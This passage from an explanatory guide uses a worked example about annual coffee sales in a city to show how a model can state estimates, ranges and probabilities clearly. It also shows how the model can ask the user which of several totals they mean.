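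Here the model writes 16 million instead of 15 so that the reader can check the figure against the formula. The range already shows the uncertainty, so the figure doesn't need extra rounding. The model gives the probability as a number because a word like "likely" could mean different things to the model and the owner. The definition comes before the inputs because better data can't correct an answer to the wrong question. The answer leaves out smaller factors, such as visitors to the city, who might add a quarter to the total. Their effect is small compared with the range, and a longer list could make the estimate more convincing than it should be. The records and the count are useful because they allow a bottom-up estimate from different data. Users who want this much detail can ask for it, as in the sample prompt, but a model could provide it unasked when the context shows that the figure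 is for a business plan.

Finally, suppose the user asks, "How much coffee do people buy in our city each year?" They might mean coffee from cafés or from anywhere, and the city might or might not include its suburbs. A range wide enough for every combination would run from about 5 million to 370 million cups, which is nearly useless. The model can answer:

> Within the official boundary, cafés sell about 16 million cups a year, and all outlets together sell about 52 million. Including the suburbs raises those totals to about 39 million and 130 million. Each total could be too high or too low by a factor of about three, and none includes coffee made at home. Which of these totals do you need?

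The four totals show the user how much each choice matters, and one statement of uncertainty is enough because the uncertainty is similar for all of them. The assumptions come first because they are the main reason the totals differ. *Beyond Quantification* argues that many important uncertainties in professional work are hard to put into numbers, such as a doctor's doubts about whether to document possible domestic abuse. The coffee question is much simpler, because the user can resolve the ambiguity in a few words. If they reply "only cafés, without the suburbs", the model can give the total of 16 million with its range of 5 to 50 million.
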